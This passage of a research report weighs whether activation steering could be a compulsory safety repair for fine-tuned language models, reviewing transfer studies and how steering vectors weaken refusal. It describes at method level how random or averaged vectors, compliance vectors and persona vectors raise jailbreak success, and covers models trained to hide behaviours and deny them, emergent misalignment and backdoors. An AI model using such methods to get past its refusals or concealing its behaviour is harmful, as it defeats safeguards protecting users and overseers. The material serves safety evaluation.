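where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over many steering vectors. The model then ran with steering switched on. Their best version prevented 44 per cent of the jailbreaks that worked on the original and lost 1.5 per cent on a test of conversational quality. Stickland and colleagues did not aim to bring harmful answers near zero. For a rule, the advance training is a feature of the model and only the later use of the vector is steering. A base developer could do the training once, but a customiser's fine-tuning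 might then undo it.

| Case | Changes the activations behind the answer | Changes the stored weights | Counts as steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time addition, conditional steering or capping | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equivalent weight edit, such as SPECTRA | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an alternative form |
| Side network that only reads activations and refuses | No | No | No, it is a classifier |
| Training a model to tolerate steering | Only through training | Yes | No, but its later steering does |

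A workable definition of steering is a specified change to the activations from which a model generates its answer. The change is made after fine-tuning and without further training, either at run time or through an equivalent weight edit. Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter, a small weight edit, would count as steering if they can state the equivalent change to the activations.

The two permitted forms still differ in ways that matter for enforcement. A weight edit stays in the file when someone copies the model, while the new operator has to reinstall a run-time vector. A run-time vector is easier to adjust or withdraw if it causes problems. With either form, an operator could set the steering strength α so low that it has no effect. A universal minimum for α would not prevent this, because the values that worked for SPECTRA differed tenfold between models. A rule would therefore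 have to specify an effect on the model's answers as well as the presence of a vector.

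## Whether one intervention works across many fine-tuned models

To certify a repair for a whole base family, a developer must build it once, from the aligned base, and show that it works on fine-tuned models it was not built for. Researchers call this "transfer". SPECTRA, the weight edit described above, transfers only in part, because its developers chose a new strength for every model they repaired. Customisers publish checkpoints too quickly for developers to keep doing this. The useful evidence comes from studies in which researchers applied one fixed repair, or one automatic procedure, to several models without adjusting it for each.

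### SafetyLock on its makers' own models

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, reported a near-perfect result. Their method, SafetyLock, works on attention heads, the small units that run in parallel inside a layer's attention step. They fed an aligned model pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question and recorded what each head produced. For every head they trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart. They kept the heads whose classifiers did best on held-back examples, which meant 24 heads in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and 48 in the 70-billion version. Each chosen head gets a safety direction θ, the average activation over safe answers minus the average over unsafe ones. While the model writes, SafetyLock adds this to the head's output:

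α·σ·θ

Here σ measures how much activations normally vary along the direction, and α sets the strength. SafetyLock adds the same vectors for every request, so it is a form of constant addition, applied to a few dozen heads instead of a whole layer. Building the directions took two to ten minutes, and installing them in a fine-tuned model took less than a hundredth of a second.

The researchers fine-tuned the two Llama models and Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model themselves. They trained some versions on 10 to 10,000 harmful dialogues, some on ten of the obedience examples that Qi's team used in 2023, and some on 50,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. In the models trained on toxic data, the harmful-response rate fell from about 60 per cent to below 1 per cent, while the response rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 99.4 to 98.1 per cent.

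Zhu and colleagues scored responses leniently. On one benchmark, they counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst mark on a five-point scale. On the other, they searched the response for set phrases, which can count an apology followed by full compliance as a refusal. Their explanation for the transfer also rests on limited evidence. They plotted the activations of the most effective head and found that safe and unsafe answers stayed apart, in the same arrangement, after every kind of fine-tuning. The plots are good evidence about that head, but only in models that one team had trained with the same learning rate.

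### The same method on other people's models

Han and Takahashi supplied the independent check. They took the directions that the SafetyLock team had released for Llama-3.2-1B and applied them, at a fixed strength of 6, to the eight derivatives of that model in their audit. They also tried RESTA, a weight edit from 2024. Its developers train a copy of the aligned base on unsafe data until it misbehaves, subtract the copy's weights from the original's, and treat the difference as a "safety vector". Adding half of that vector to a fine-tuned model's weights is the repair:

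θ′ = θ_fine-tuned + 0.5·(θ_base − θ_unsafe)

The table compares the results with those for Han and Takahashi's own method, the Safety Direction Adapter (SDA). The top row shows the average score of the eight unrepaired models, and the other rows show the change from that average. As in the audit, a higher score is better on every measure, including over-refusal.

| Repair | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average of the four |
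|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

SafetyLock made these models safer by only 5.8 points, whereas one would expect an almost complete repair from its developers' figures. It also raised the share of harmless test requests that the models refused from an already high 70 per cent to almost 84 per cent.

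The drop in general ability is harder to interpret. Half of that score comes from MMLU, a test with four options per question, so guessing would contribute about 12.5 points. The derivatives scored 7.3 before any repair, probably because they were failing to give answers that the judges could mark, and SafetyLock made this worse. Han and Takahashi accept that the measure provides little information about side effects in models this small.

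The re-test was also somewhat unfair to SafetyLock. Nobody tuned its strength for a 1-billion-weight model, and the smallest model in the original experiments was eight times that size. The test also favored the adapter, because Han and Takahashi computed its direction from other prompts in the same 15 benchmarks. They tried six ways of computing it and put forward two of the better ones. The table is therefore weak evidence that the adapter beats SafetyLock, but much better evidence that a repair can look complete on its makers' own fine-tuned models and do far less on models that other people fine-tuned.

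RESTA edits the model's weights and uses no steering, yet it matched the adapter's overall gain and was the only one of the three repairs that reduced over-refusal.

### How the Safety Direction Adapter works

The adapter starts from a direction v of length 1, which comes from the difference-of-averages recipe described above. In the version that Han and Takahashi favour, each layer has its own v. For each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they add

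ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

to the fine-tuned model, where λ sets the strength. This is the form of SPECTRA's edit without the filter Π, so the same algebra gives

h′ = h + λ(vᵀh)v

Since vᵀh is the projection of h onto v, the patch multiplies that projection by 1 + λ and leaves the rest of h unchanged. With λ = 0.2, the usual setting for the small models, the output of each patched matrix is 20 per cent larger along the safety direction. The adapter meets the definition of steering proposed above because the edit has an exact equivalent in activations. Like SPECTRA, it is in theory weak where little of the signal remains.

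Extraction takes a minute or two on a single graphics processor and produces a small adapter file, which a deployer can load onto any model with the same base and later remove. A library with one file per base family would cover every derivative, including future ones, as a certificate for a base family would need.

### What "gap recovery" measures

To express how much of the damage the patch repairs, Han and Takahashi define gap recovery as

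R = 100 × (S_patched − S_unpatched) / (S_base − S_unpatched)

where S is a score. A value of 100 means the model is back at the aligned base's level, and a higher value means it has passed it. They calculate R only when fine-tuning cost more than one point, since dividing by a very small gap gives meaningless numbers.

For the Llama-3.2-1B group, the safety score fell by 4.9 points and then rose by 8.5, a recovery of 173 per cent. Across all four measures the recovery was 55 per cent. Both figures are less reliable than they look, because three of the eight models probably never had the aligned base's safety training to lose. The other five lost less than one point of safety on average, so their safety recovery is undefined under Han and Takahashi's one-point rule.

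Those five still gained 1.6 points on the four-measure average, so "improves" describes the patch's effect on genuine derivatives better than "recovers".

The size of the safety gain also depends heavily on how the answers are labelled. The three judge models were unanimous only 22 per cent of the time. Taking the majority label gives the gain of 8.5 points. Counting an answer as safe if any one judge labels it safe gives 26.6 points for the same text, and simple rules that match refusal phrases give 1.2. With a single judge, the gain on the small models can turn into a loss, so even the direction of that result is uncertain. In one case the label changed from compliance to refusal although the two answers opened with the same words.

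### Averages hide the models that got worse

Someone deploying a particular model needs to know how the adapter will affect that model. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives scored worse on the four-measure average with the adapter than without it: Vikhr-Instruct by 1.8 points, CyberXP Agent by 1.1 and code-instruct by 2.0. Vikhr-Instruct and CyberXP Agent already scored above the aligned base without the adapter, so requiring it for the whole family would have lowered the scores of two models that had no overall deficit to repair.

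None of the four small Qwen derivatives got worse, and they gained 2.8 points on average. But there were losses again in the larger models.

| Base family | Derivatives | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average | Derivatives worse on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 | 0 |
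| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 | 2 |

Seven of the 20 derivatives ended up worse. At 27 billion weights, the models became safer but refused many more harmless requests and lost some ability, so the average fell slightly. Han and Takahashi conclude that scale amplifies the trade-off. But they also doubled λ from 0.2 to 0.4 for the two larger families, and a stronger intervention would produce the same pattern by itself. Separating the two explanations would require running the larger models at 0.2.

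Some of the harm comes from the prompts used to extract v. The harmless ones included questions from the over-refusal and ability benchmarks, so the patch pushes models away from how they process such questions. When Han and Takahashi replaced these prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions, Vikhr-Instruct went from losing 1.8 points to gaining 0.5. A small Qwen model trained on harmful dialogue went from gaining 0.2 points to gaining 2.8, although its safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. They tried this on only those two models, which they had picked as hard cases. The fix is promising, but it also means that two adapters with the same name, formula and strength can help or harm the same model, depending on which harmless prompts were used to extract v.

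A proportional push may have the least to amplify in models that have lost the most refusal. Four models whose makers had deliberately removed refusal are a useful test of this. Their averages changed by +1.1, −0.8, −2.3 and +2.0 points, a mean change of zero. Four models with mixed results are thin evidence, but they give no reason to expect the adapter to restore refusal that was deliberately removed.

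### How far fine-tuning moves the refusal direction

SafetyLock and the adapter both rely on the aligned base's direction keeping its meaning in the fine-tuned model. Han and Takahashi checked this by extracting a refusal direction from every derivative and comparing it with the base's at one middle layer. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are unrelated.

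Much of that range comes from the three lowest values in the Llama-3.2-1B group, 0.18, 0.40 and 0.41, which belong to the pre-instruct release and two models probably built from it. The five models derived from the instruct release score between 0.86 and 1.00. Ordinary customisation seems to leave the direction roughly in place. Across all four families, ten of the eleven remaining models trained for a task, to screen content or to change political outlook score 0.86 or higher. The large rotations among models derived from an instruct release come mostly from training that directly targets safety behaviour. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on harmful dialogue scores 0.21, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen with refusal removed scores 0.57.

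The repair may not work even where the direction has stayed the same. The table shows the similarity alongside the average loss before repair and the change the adapter made.

| Derivative | Similarity to the base's direction | Average loss before repair | Change with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama, 1B) | 0.18 | 14.3 | +6.5 |
| hh_harmful (Llama, 8B) | 0.21 | 17.5 | +5.8 |
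| code-instruct (Llama, 1B) | 0.41 | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| Abliterated (Qwen, 27B) | 0.57 | 4.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | 0.71 | 0.9 | +5.2 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen, 1.7B) | 0.97 | 13.8 | +0.1 |
| APIGen-FC (Llama, 1B) | 0.98 | 3.9 | +4.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama, 1B) | 0.98 | −3.0 | −1.8 |

Two of the models with the least similar directions gained the most. Sushi-Coder, whose direction had barely moved, gained almost nothing, even though it had lost more than 13 points on both safety and cyber misuse. Among the 12 small derivatives, the rank correlation between similarity and benefit was about −0.4, so if anything the repair helped more where the direction had moved further. Across all 20 models, the correlation was no stronger than 0.3.

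The similarity score is unstable. Measuring at another layer or averaging over more tokens shifts it by about 0.5 for several models. Han and Takahashi conclude that the score should not be used to decide whether to apply the patch. This means certifiers can't rely on it to predict the patch's benefit instead of running thousands of test prompts on every new model.

Geometry is such a poor guide partly because fine-tuning can reduce safety without targeting the refusal direction. In the small models, the weight changes made by fine-tuning had an alignment of about 0.022 with the base's refusal direction, which is what a random direction would give in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the width of these models (1/√2,048). Several of the models still lost a lot of safety. The damage probably lies partly in how later layers use the signal, or in other directions altogether, and a patch along v can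 only compensate for it.

According to Han and Takahashi, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Hongzhe Du and others, 2025) found that refusal directions can differ between a model and a further-trained version of it, and that steering transferred poorly from the earlier version to the later one. The change of layer in the SPECTRA experiment is another limit on using one intervention across models.

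### HyperSafe: a new network for each checkpoint

An alternative to using a fixed repair is to generate new ones automatically. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The team trained it at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia.

1. Fine-tune an aligned base on many harmless datasets, one model per dataset.
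2. For each fine-tuned model, train a small side network that reads the model's activations and scores a prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful).
3. Record each model's "fingerprint", its average activation at every layer over 50 prompts from its own field.
4. Train the hypernetwork to produce a working side network from the fingerprint alone.

A deployer with a new model from the same base then runs 50 prompts through it and feeds the resulting fingerprint to the hypernetwork. This produces a matching side network in under a minute, with no further training. The side network adds 3 to 4 per cent to the model's size. Prompts that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and all others go to the unchanged fine-tuned model.

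For both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, Aliev and colleagues tested transfer by training the hypernetwork on 18 datasets and applying it to models fine-tuned on four others. They repeated this with three different sets of four. Fine-tuning had raised the average harmful-response rate from 0–5 per cent to 19–31 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark. HyperSafe brought it below 1 per cent on every held-out model. In the most extreme case, a Llama fine-tuned on OpenHermes, a set of general instructions, complied with 86 per cent of AdvBench requests without the side network and none with it. Average task accuracy fell by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen, although two of the Llama models lost more than three points each.

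As a test of transfer this is the best design of those described here. The held-out models were truly new to the system, there were 24 of them, and two of the three safety benchmarks played no part in training. The researchers also reused side networks made for low-rank fine-tunes on four models that they had trained in full on the same data. The average harmful-response rate there fell from 14.6 to 0.1 per cent, so the result is not confined to LoRA. (For some of the low-rank models in that comparison, the starting rates differ sharply from those in the main results. The model tuned on the ARC science questions starts at 8.6 per cent in one place and 41.7 in another, and the paper does not explain why.)

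HyperSafe only decides whether to let the model answer, so under the definition above it is a classifier, not steering. Its success supports fitting a classifier to each model more than it supports requiring steering.

Every dataset in the experiment was harmless, and the same team fine-tuned all the models with much the same recipe. The experiment did not test models trained on harmful text or stripped of refusal, whose fingerprints would differ from any the hypernetwork was trained on. Variety in the training set clearly matters. When the researchers left out the instruction-following datasets, the harmful-response rate on held-out models rose from 0.05 to 4.88 per cent.

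A single automated judge scored the answers, and it came from the same project as BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the harmful prompts for training. More seriously, the researchers ran no over-refusal benchmark. They measured harmless behaviour with the models' own tasks, such as school mathematics and news classification, which hardly resemble harmful requests. A network that blocked every alarming-looking question would therefore lose little on those tasks. This design could plausibly over-block. When the team removed the part of the training that checks the network on safe prompts, average accuracy fell from 61.6 to 48.9 per cent while the harmful-response rate stayed at zero, so the safety figures alone would not have shown the loss.

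### Honesty steering on models trained to deceive

All the repairs so far target refusal. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering for honesty transfers to models with more troubling faults than weakened refusal. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake and a user asks about it, then had Llama-3.3-70B answer each one both when told to be truthful and when told to deflect. A classifier trained on the activations gave them a direction v and a boundary m between honest and dishonest text.

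One of their methods, Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, reflects activations across that boundary. If a token's projection ρ onto v is below m, the method computes

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

and otherwise it changes nothing. The push grows as the projection falls, the reverse of SPECTRA and the adapter. With the invented numbers used earlier, a boundary of 4 and α = 1, a projection of 3 moves to 5 and a projection of −1 moves to 9. The method therefore gives the largest correction to the most misaligned activations, which is where a proportional push fails. It depends on ordinary text sitting above the boundary, however. In those same numbers, a harmless request at 2.5 would move to 5.5 and be refused. A related method, Steer-to-Target-Projection, moves every token below the boundary to one fixed value.

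Herbster and colleagues then applied the honesty direction from the aligned model to fine-tuned versions of it. Some came from AuditBench, a set of models trained to carry a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. An automated investigator tries to identify the behaviour. It succeeded 80 to 90 per cent of the time with the honesty direction as a tool, compared with about 40 per cent with the original benchmark's steering tool, which was no better than having no steering tool. This is a strong result for auditing, but weaker evidence of repair, because the steering made the models admit to the behaviour and the experiment does not show that they stopped engaging in it.

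The other fine-tuned model, trained on risky financial advice, had emergent misalignment. Its honesty score on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure, had fallen from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Steering raised the score to 79.4 with the fixed-target method and 74.6 with the mirror method.

Those figures are well above the aligned model's, which suggests that steering did more than restore what fine-tuning had removed. On the aligned model, the same two methods reached 81.2 and 75.5 per cent. Steering therefore transferred in the sense that it worked almost equally well on both models, but it increases honesty on this test whether or not fine-tuning has damaged the model. It was less effective on general questions. Fine-tuning had raised the share of misaligned answers to these from zero to 40.7 per cent, and steering lowered it only to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending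 on the method.

The researchers infer that emergent misalignment leaves the honesty direction where it was. Han and Takahashi's results give reason for caution, because the adapter in their experiment worked on models whose directions had moved a long way and failed on some whose directions had not. A successful repair therefore doesn't show that the direction stayed in place. The evidence also comes from only one emergently misaligned model and one architecture. The researchers give only about a 60 per cent chance that directions from an aligned checkpoint survive realistic amounts of fine-tuning, and about a 40 per cent chance that such steering can be left permanently on without calibrating it for each deployment.

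### Other families, later training and backdoors

A repair made for one base family cannot be copied directly to another. Two models trained separately have no common coordinate system, so the 500th number in one model's activations does not correspond to the 500th in the other's. Han and Takahashi compared the refusal directions of their small Llama and Qwen models at matching depths and got a similarity of about −0.05, as expected for unrelated directions. They cite 2025 work by Narmeen Oozeer and others that gets around this by learning a map from one model's activations to another's, but someone has to build and test that map for each pair of models.

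Steering settings don't carry over from one base model to another. Honesty steering worked best about a third of the way through Llama-3.3-70B, at layer 26 of 80, but halfway through Qwen3.6-27B. Certifiers would have to issue a separate certificate for each family of base models.

Han and Takahashi, Aliev's team and Herbster's team all applied their repair last, to a finished checkpoint. That order suits a deployer who patches a model just before release. Their results don't show whether the repair would survive later training, which matters to a base developer who builds the steering into the aligned model's weights and hopes it will last in every customised version. Fine-tuning weakened refusal even though its alignment with the refusal direction was near random, so it might also weaken the built-in steering without targeting it. A customiser could reapply the repair after each round of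 training, since this takes seconds or minutes, but the existing test results would still be for the older checkpoint.

Backdoors are an even harder problem. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, that someone planted during training. The trigger can set off behaviour unrelated to the refusal of harmful requests, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger will see nothing wrong before or after the repair. Han and Takahashi designed the adapter for ordinary drift and point to separate methods for repairing planted triggers. None of the experiments above shows that a transferred direction can switch off a backdoor.

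### Which kinds of fine-tuning a repair has survived

| Kind of fine-tuning | Best evidence for a transferred repair | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless task training | HyperSafe on 24 held-out models; the adapter on public ones | Strong for a classifier, without an over-refusal test; mixed for steering |
| Training on harmful text | SafetyLock on its makers' models; the adapter on two public ones | Near-complete in the makers' tests; the adapter recovered about a third of one model's loss and almost none of the other's |
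| Deliberate removal of refusal | The adapter on four public models | No average benefit |
| Emergent misalignment | Honesty steering on one model | Honesty restored, about half of the misaligned answers remained |
| Hidden behaviours | Honesty steering on AuditBench | The models confessed; nobody showed that the behaviour stopped |
| Planted backdoors | None of these experiments | Not shown |
| Further training after the repair | None of these experiments | Not shown |

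For steering itself, the evidence best supports the claim that a direction taken once from an aligned base usually makes ordinary fine-tuned versions of that base somewhat safer, by an amount that depends on the judge. Premise 3 of the case for compulsory steering requires the repair to work on every untested model. With the adapter, about one model in three came out worse overall, and neither the model's description nor the geometry of its refusal direction reliably predicted which ones. HyperSafe comes closer to the required reliability, but it is a classifier, and it does so only on the easiest kind of fine-tuning.

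Automated attacks such as GCG could widen the gap further, but Han and Takahashi did not try them and used fixed lists of prompts instead. They advise deployers to test each model with and without the adapter before a high-stakes release, and to treat an untested patch as a stopgap. A developer who follows that advice is certifying each model individually, starting from the base family's adapter.

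## How steering can itself reduce safety or usefulness

Requiring every deployer to install steering would also spread any harm that steering causes. The re-test of SafetyLock showed one such problem, over-refusal. A more troubling one is that steering can weaken refusal itself, even when the person who chose the vector meant no harm.

### Random vectors and harmless concepts

Steering a model in a random direction can make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested this on open chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1 families, with 3 to 70 billion weights. Without steering, the models refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories. Random steering raised the harmful-response rate to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and the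 prompt.

The researchers scaled each push to the model, setting

α = c·μ

where μ is the average length of the activations at the chosen layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used the middle layer and c = 0.75, which lowered its MMLU score by less than 1 per cent. A developer who checked only general ability would have noticed nothing. Across 1,000 random vectors and all 100 requests, Llama complied 4.6 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8 per cent.

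The paper's figures are inconsistent. Its conclusion gives 10 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, and a comparison involving the 70-billion-parameter Llama implies a rate of about 25 per cent for random vectors, well above the headline range. The effect's existence is therefore more certain than its size.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of components, many of which people can label with a concept. Of 1,000 features, 668 made the model comply with at least five of the harmful requests. The most damaging one, labelled "brand identity", made it comply with 49. But a feature that made the model comply with one request usually failed on others, so a developer can't identify the dangerous features by testing a few prompts.

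Random vectors can also be combined into an effective attack. The researchers averaged 20 vectors that had each got a model to explain how to make a bomb, then tried the result on the other 99 requests. Compliance rose about fourfold on average compared with ordinary random vectors, and in Falcon3-7B it went from 5.7 to 63.4 per cent. An attacker needs only a way to supply vectors and read the answers, not access to the weights. A steering mandate would therefore create a new weakness if it led providers to let customers supply their own vectors.

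### Vectors built for helpfulness, format and personality

Developers don't deploy random vectors, so studies of useful ones are more relevant. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors that a developer might want. They made a compliance vector, meant to reduce over-refusal, by contrasting replies that comply with 100 harmless instructions and replies that refuse them. They made a JSON vector by contrasting requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read.

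Both vectors had their intended effects. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 61 to 74 per cent, and the compliance vector cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless prompts from 2 per cent to zero. But on 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the compliance vector also raised Llama-3-8B's harmful-response rate from 2 to 38.5 per cent, a far larger change than the two-point drop in refusals. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate from zero to 11.5 per cent.

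Steering also helped jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. An automated attack that combines several persuasion tactics succeeded on 77 per cent of requests against the original Llama-2, 95 per cent with the compliance vector and 89 per cent with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also became more successful, but Xiong and colleagues ran those on only 50 requests, and the smallest increase was two extra successes.

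The compliance result is less surprising than the JSON result, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, while the JSON vector has no obvious connection with safety. Xiong and colleagues trace the damage to the first few tokens of the reply, where steering changed the model's next-word probabilities most. Safety training relies heavily on openings such as "I cannot", and a model tends to continue as it began. A reply that starts with a JSON bracket skips the usual refusal opening, so the model is more likely to go on to comply.

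*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested vectors for personality traits and opinions in six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The shift was typically under 15 points for plain harmful requests and much larger when the prompt also contained a simple jailbreak, such as an instruction not to apologise or refuse.

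A steering vector's label was a poor predictor of its effect on jailbreaking. Steering towards sycophancy, or flattering agreement, generally made models easier to jailbreak, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems, which sounds more worrying, made them harder to jailbreak.

### How much the refusal direction explains

Li and colleagues attribute these effects to overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, adding a vector v with strength m changes an activation's projection onto r by m(v·r). A trait vector that points partly away from refusal therefore lowers the projection, regardless of the trait's name.

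For each model, the researchers compared every vector's cosine similarity to r with its effect on one of the jailbreaks. Similarity explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in that effect in five of the six models, but 2 per cent in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

They then removed the overlap from each vector before steering with it:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

In the five larger models, this typically removed 15 to 25 per cent of the effect, whereas it should have removed nearly all of it if the overlap were the whole cause. So the similarity predicts harm well but directly accounts for only a small part of it. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, including r, and that later layers may partly rebuild what was removed.

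Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their harmful features and the refusal direction. Random vectors should also have little overlap with it, since random directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Both findings can be right, because a trait vector can weaken refusal by pointing away from the refusal direction, while adding a large vector in almost any direction can disrupt the computation that produces refusal.

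### Does the objection apply to safety vectors?

Supporters of compulsory steering can reply that nobody designed these vectors to make a model safer. The results of Li and colleagues support this reply, because vectors that pointed towards refusal made models harder to jailbreak. However, those vectors also caused over-refusal. One of them, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, sharply raised the share of harmless requests that Qwen models refused.

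The difference in steering strength also supports the reply. Korznikov's team added a vector three-quarters as long as a typical activation. At its usual setting of λ = 0.2, the Safety Direction Adapter changes each patched matrix's output by at most 20 per cent of that output's length, and usually by much less, though the changes add up over many layers. Adding a constant vector has no such limit, so its strength needs to be set more carefully.

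But the reply covers only refusal vectors, and other vectors can also have a safety purpose. Safety researchers generally want models to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them. In a later study by two members of Li's team, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards corrigibility raised the success rate of attacks by 18 points. A rule that required steering for honesty or corrigibility could therefore weaken refusal while improving the trait it was meant to improve.

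Refusal vectors can also reduce safety, as one attack became slightly more successful on the repaired medical Llama. But nothing in the evidence suggests that refusal steering often does the kind of damage the compliance vector did.

### Three kinds of side effect

To judge a particular vector, one needs to know which side effects to test for. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), divide specificity, the extent to which steering changes only what it should, into three kinds:

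- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays intact. A vector that reduces over-refusal, for example, should leave the refusal of harmful requests alone.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unfamiliar conditions, such as a jailbreak.

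Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Only two had been tested for control specificity, and none for robust specificity. The researchers ran all three specificity tests on vectors meant to reduce over-refusal. The table shows the percentages before and after steering with the difference-of-averages method. The examples used to build the vector included refusals of harmful requests, so that steering would preserve those refusals.

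| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | MMLU accuracy (general) | Safe on plain harmful requests (control) | Safe on jailbreaks (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

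Only the last column shows the problem with steering, which looks worthwhile from the first three. The problem appeared with all five methods that Goyal and Daumé tried, including one designed to keep the refusal of harmful requests separate. They found that adding a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer the jailbroken one.

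A safety vector steers in the opposite direction, so these numbers are not evidence that it would weaken a model against jailbreaks. The framework still applies with the roles swapped. For a vector that strengthens refusal, the related behaviour to protect is answering harmless requests, and the robust test is whether the model still answers them when they look alarming or come in an unusual form. SPECTRA passed the easier version of this test, on mostly bland instructions. The adapter's losses on over-refusal benchmarks suggest that the harder version matters more.

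### Vectors taken from a badly trained model

A steering vector can also carry faults from the model it came from. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the insecure-code dataset that had produced broad bad behaviour in earlier work. They ran the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, averaged the difference in activations, and added it to the original model's activations without changing its weights.

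The steered model gave coherent harmful answers to 23 per cent of requests on one benchmark and 35 per cent on another, up from zero before steering. The fine-tuned model's rates were 20 and 29 per cent. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in five other models, with the highest rate, 62 per cent, in Qwen2.5-32B.

Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the headline results show a broad loss of refusal, which is narrower than emergent misalignment in the sense used earlier. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on *secure* code caused no comparable harm, and the researchers say their results do not mean that steering is inherently unsafe.

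They do support checking where a steering vector came from. A deployer could download a vector from someone else's model and add it to weights that had passed every safety test. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend testing the steered model that users will interact with, not just the weights.

Steering strength makes that test harder to interpret. As the researchers increased it, the harmful-response rate rose from 0.3 per cent to 37 per cent and then fell to zero. At the highest setting, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the fall reflected the model breaking down rather than becoming safer.

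### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Steering's safety cost may be largely avoidable. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, describe a way to correct a vector after someone has built it. (They call the method CAST, but it has nothing to do with the conditional steering method of the same name.) Where the earlier study removed the known refusal direction, they search for whichever direction q does the most damage and remove that:

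v* = v − (v·q)q

The search picks q so that the steered model is at least as likely as the unsteered one to begin refusing a harmful request. The vector must also keep most of its intended effect, and the model must not refuse more harmless requests. After removing q, the method stretches the vector back to its original length.

Li and Kasneci tested this on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The seven test conditions were plain harmful requests and six jailbreaks, three of which were not used in the search. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded across traits and conditions, with the percentage for the worst combination in brackets.

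| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Corrected vector | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

This is strong evidence that most of the added risk comes from a part of the vector that the developer does not need. Across all the strengths tested, however, the average attack success rate was still up to 4.6 points above the unsteered model's. Refusals of borderline harmless requests rose by up to 3.2 points, and in Qwen2.5-14B the corrected vectors kept only about three-quarters of their intended effect when steering towards a trait. The harmful and useful parts are also less separate than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers dropped both constraints in one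 test, false refusals rose by 50 points.

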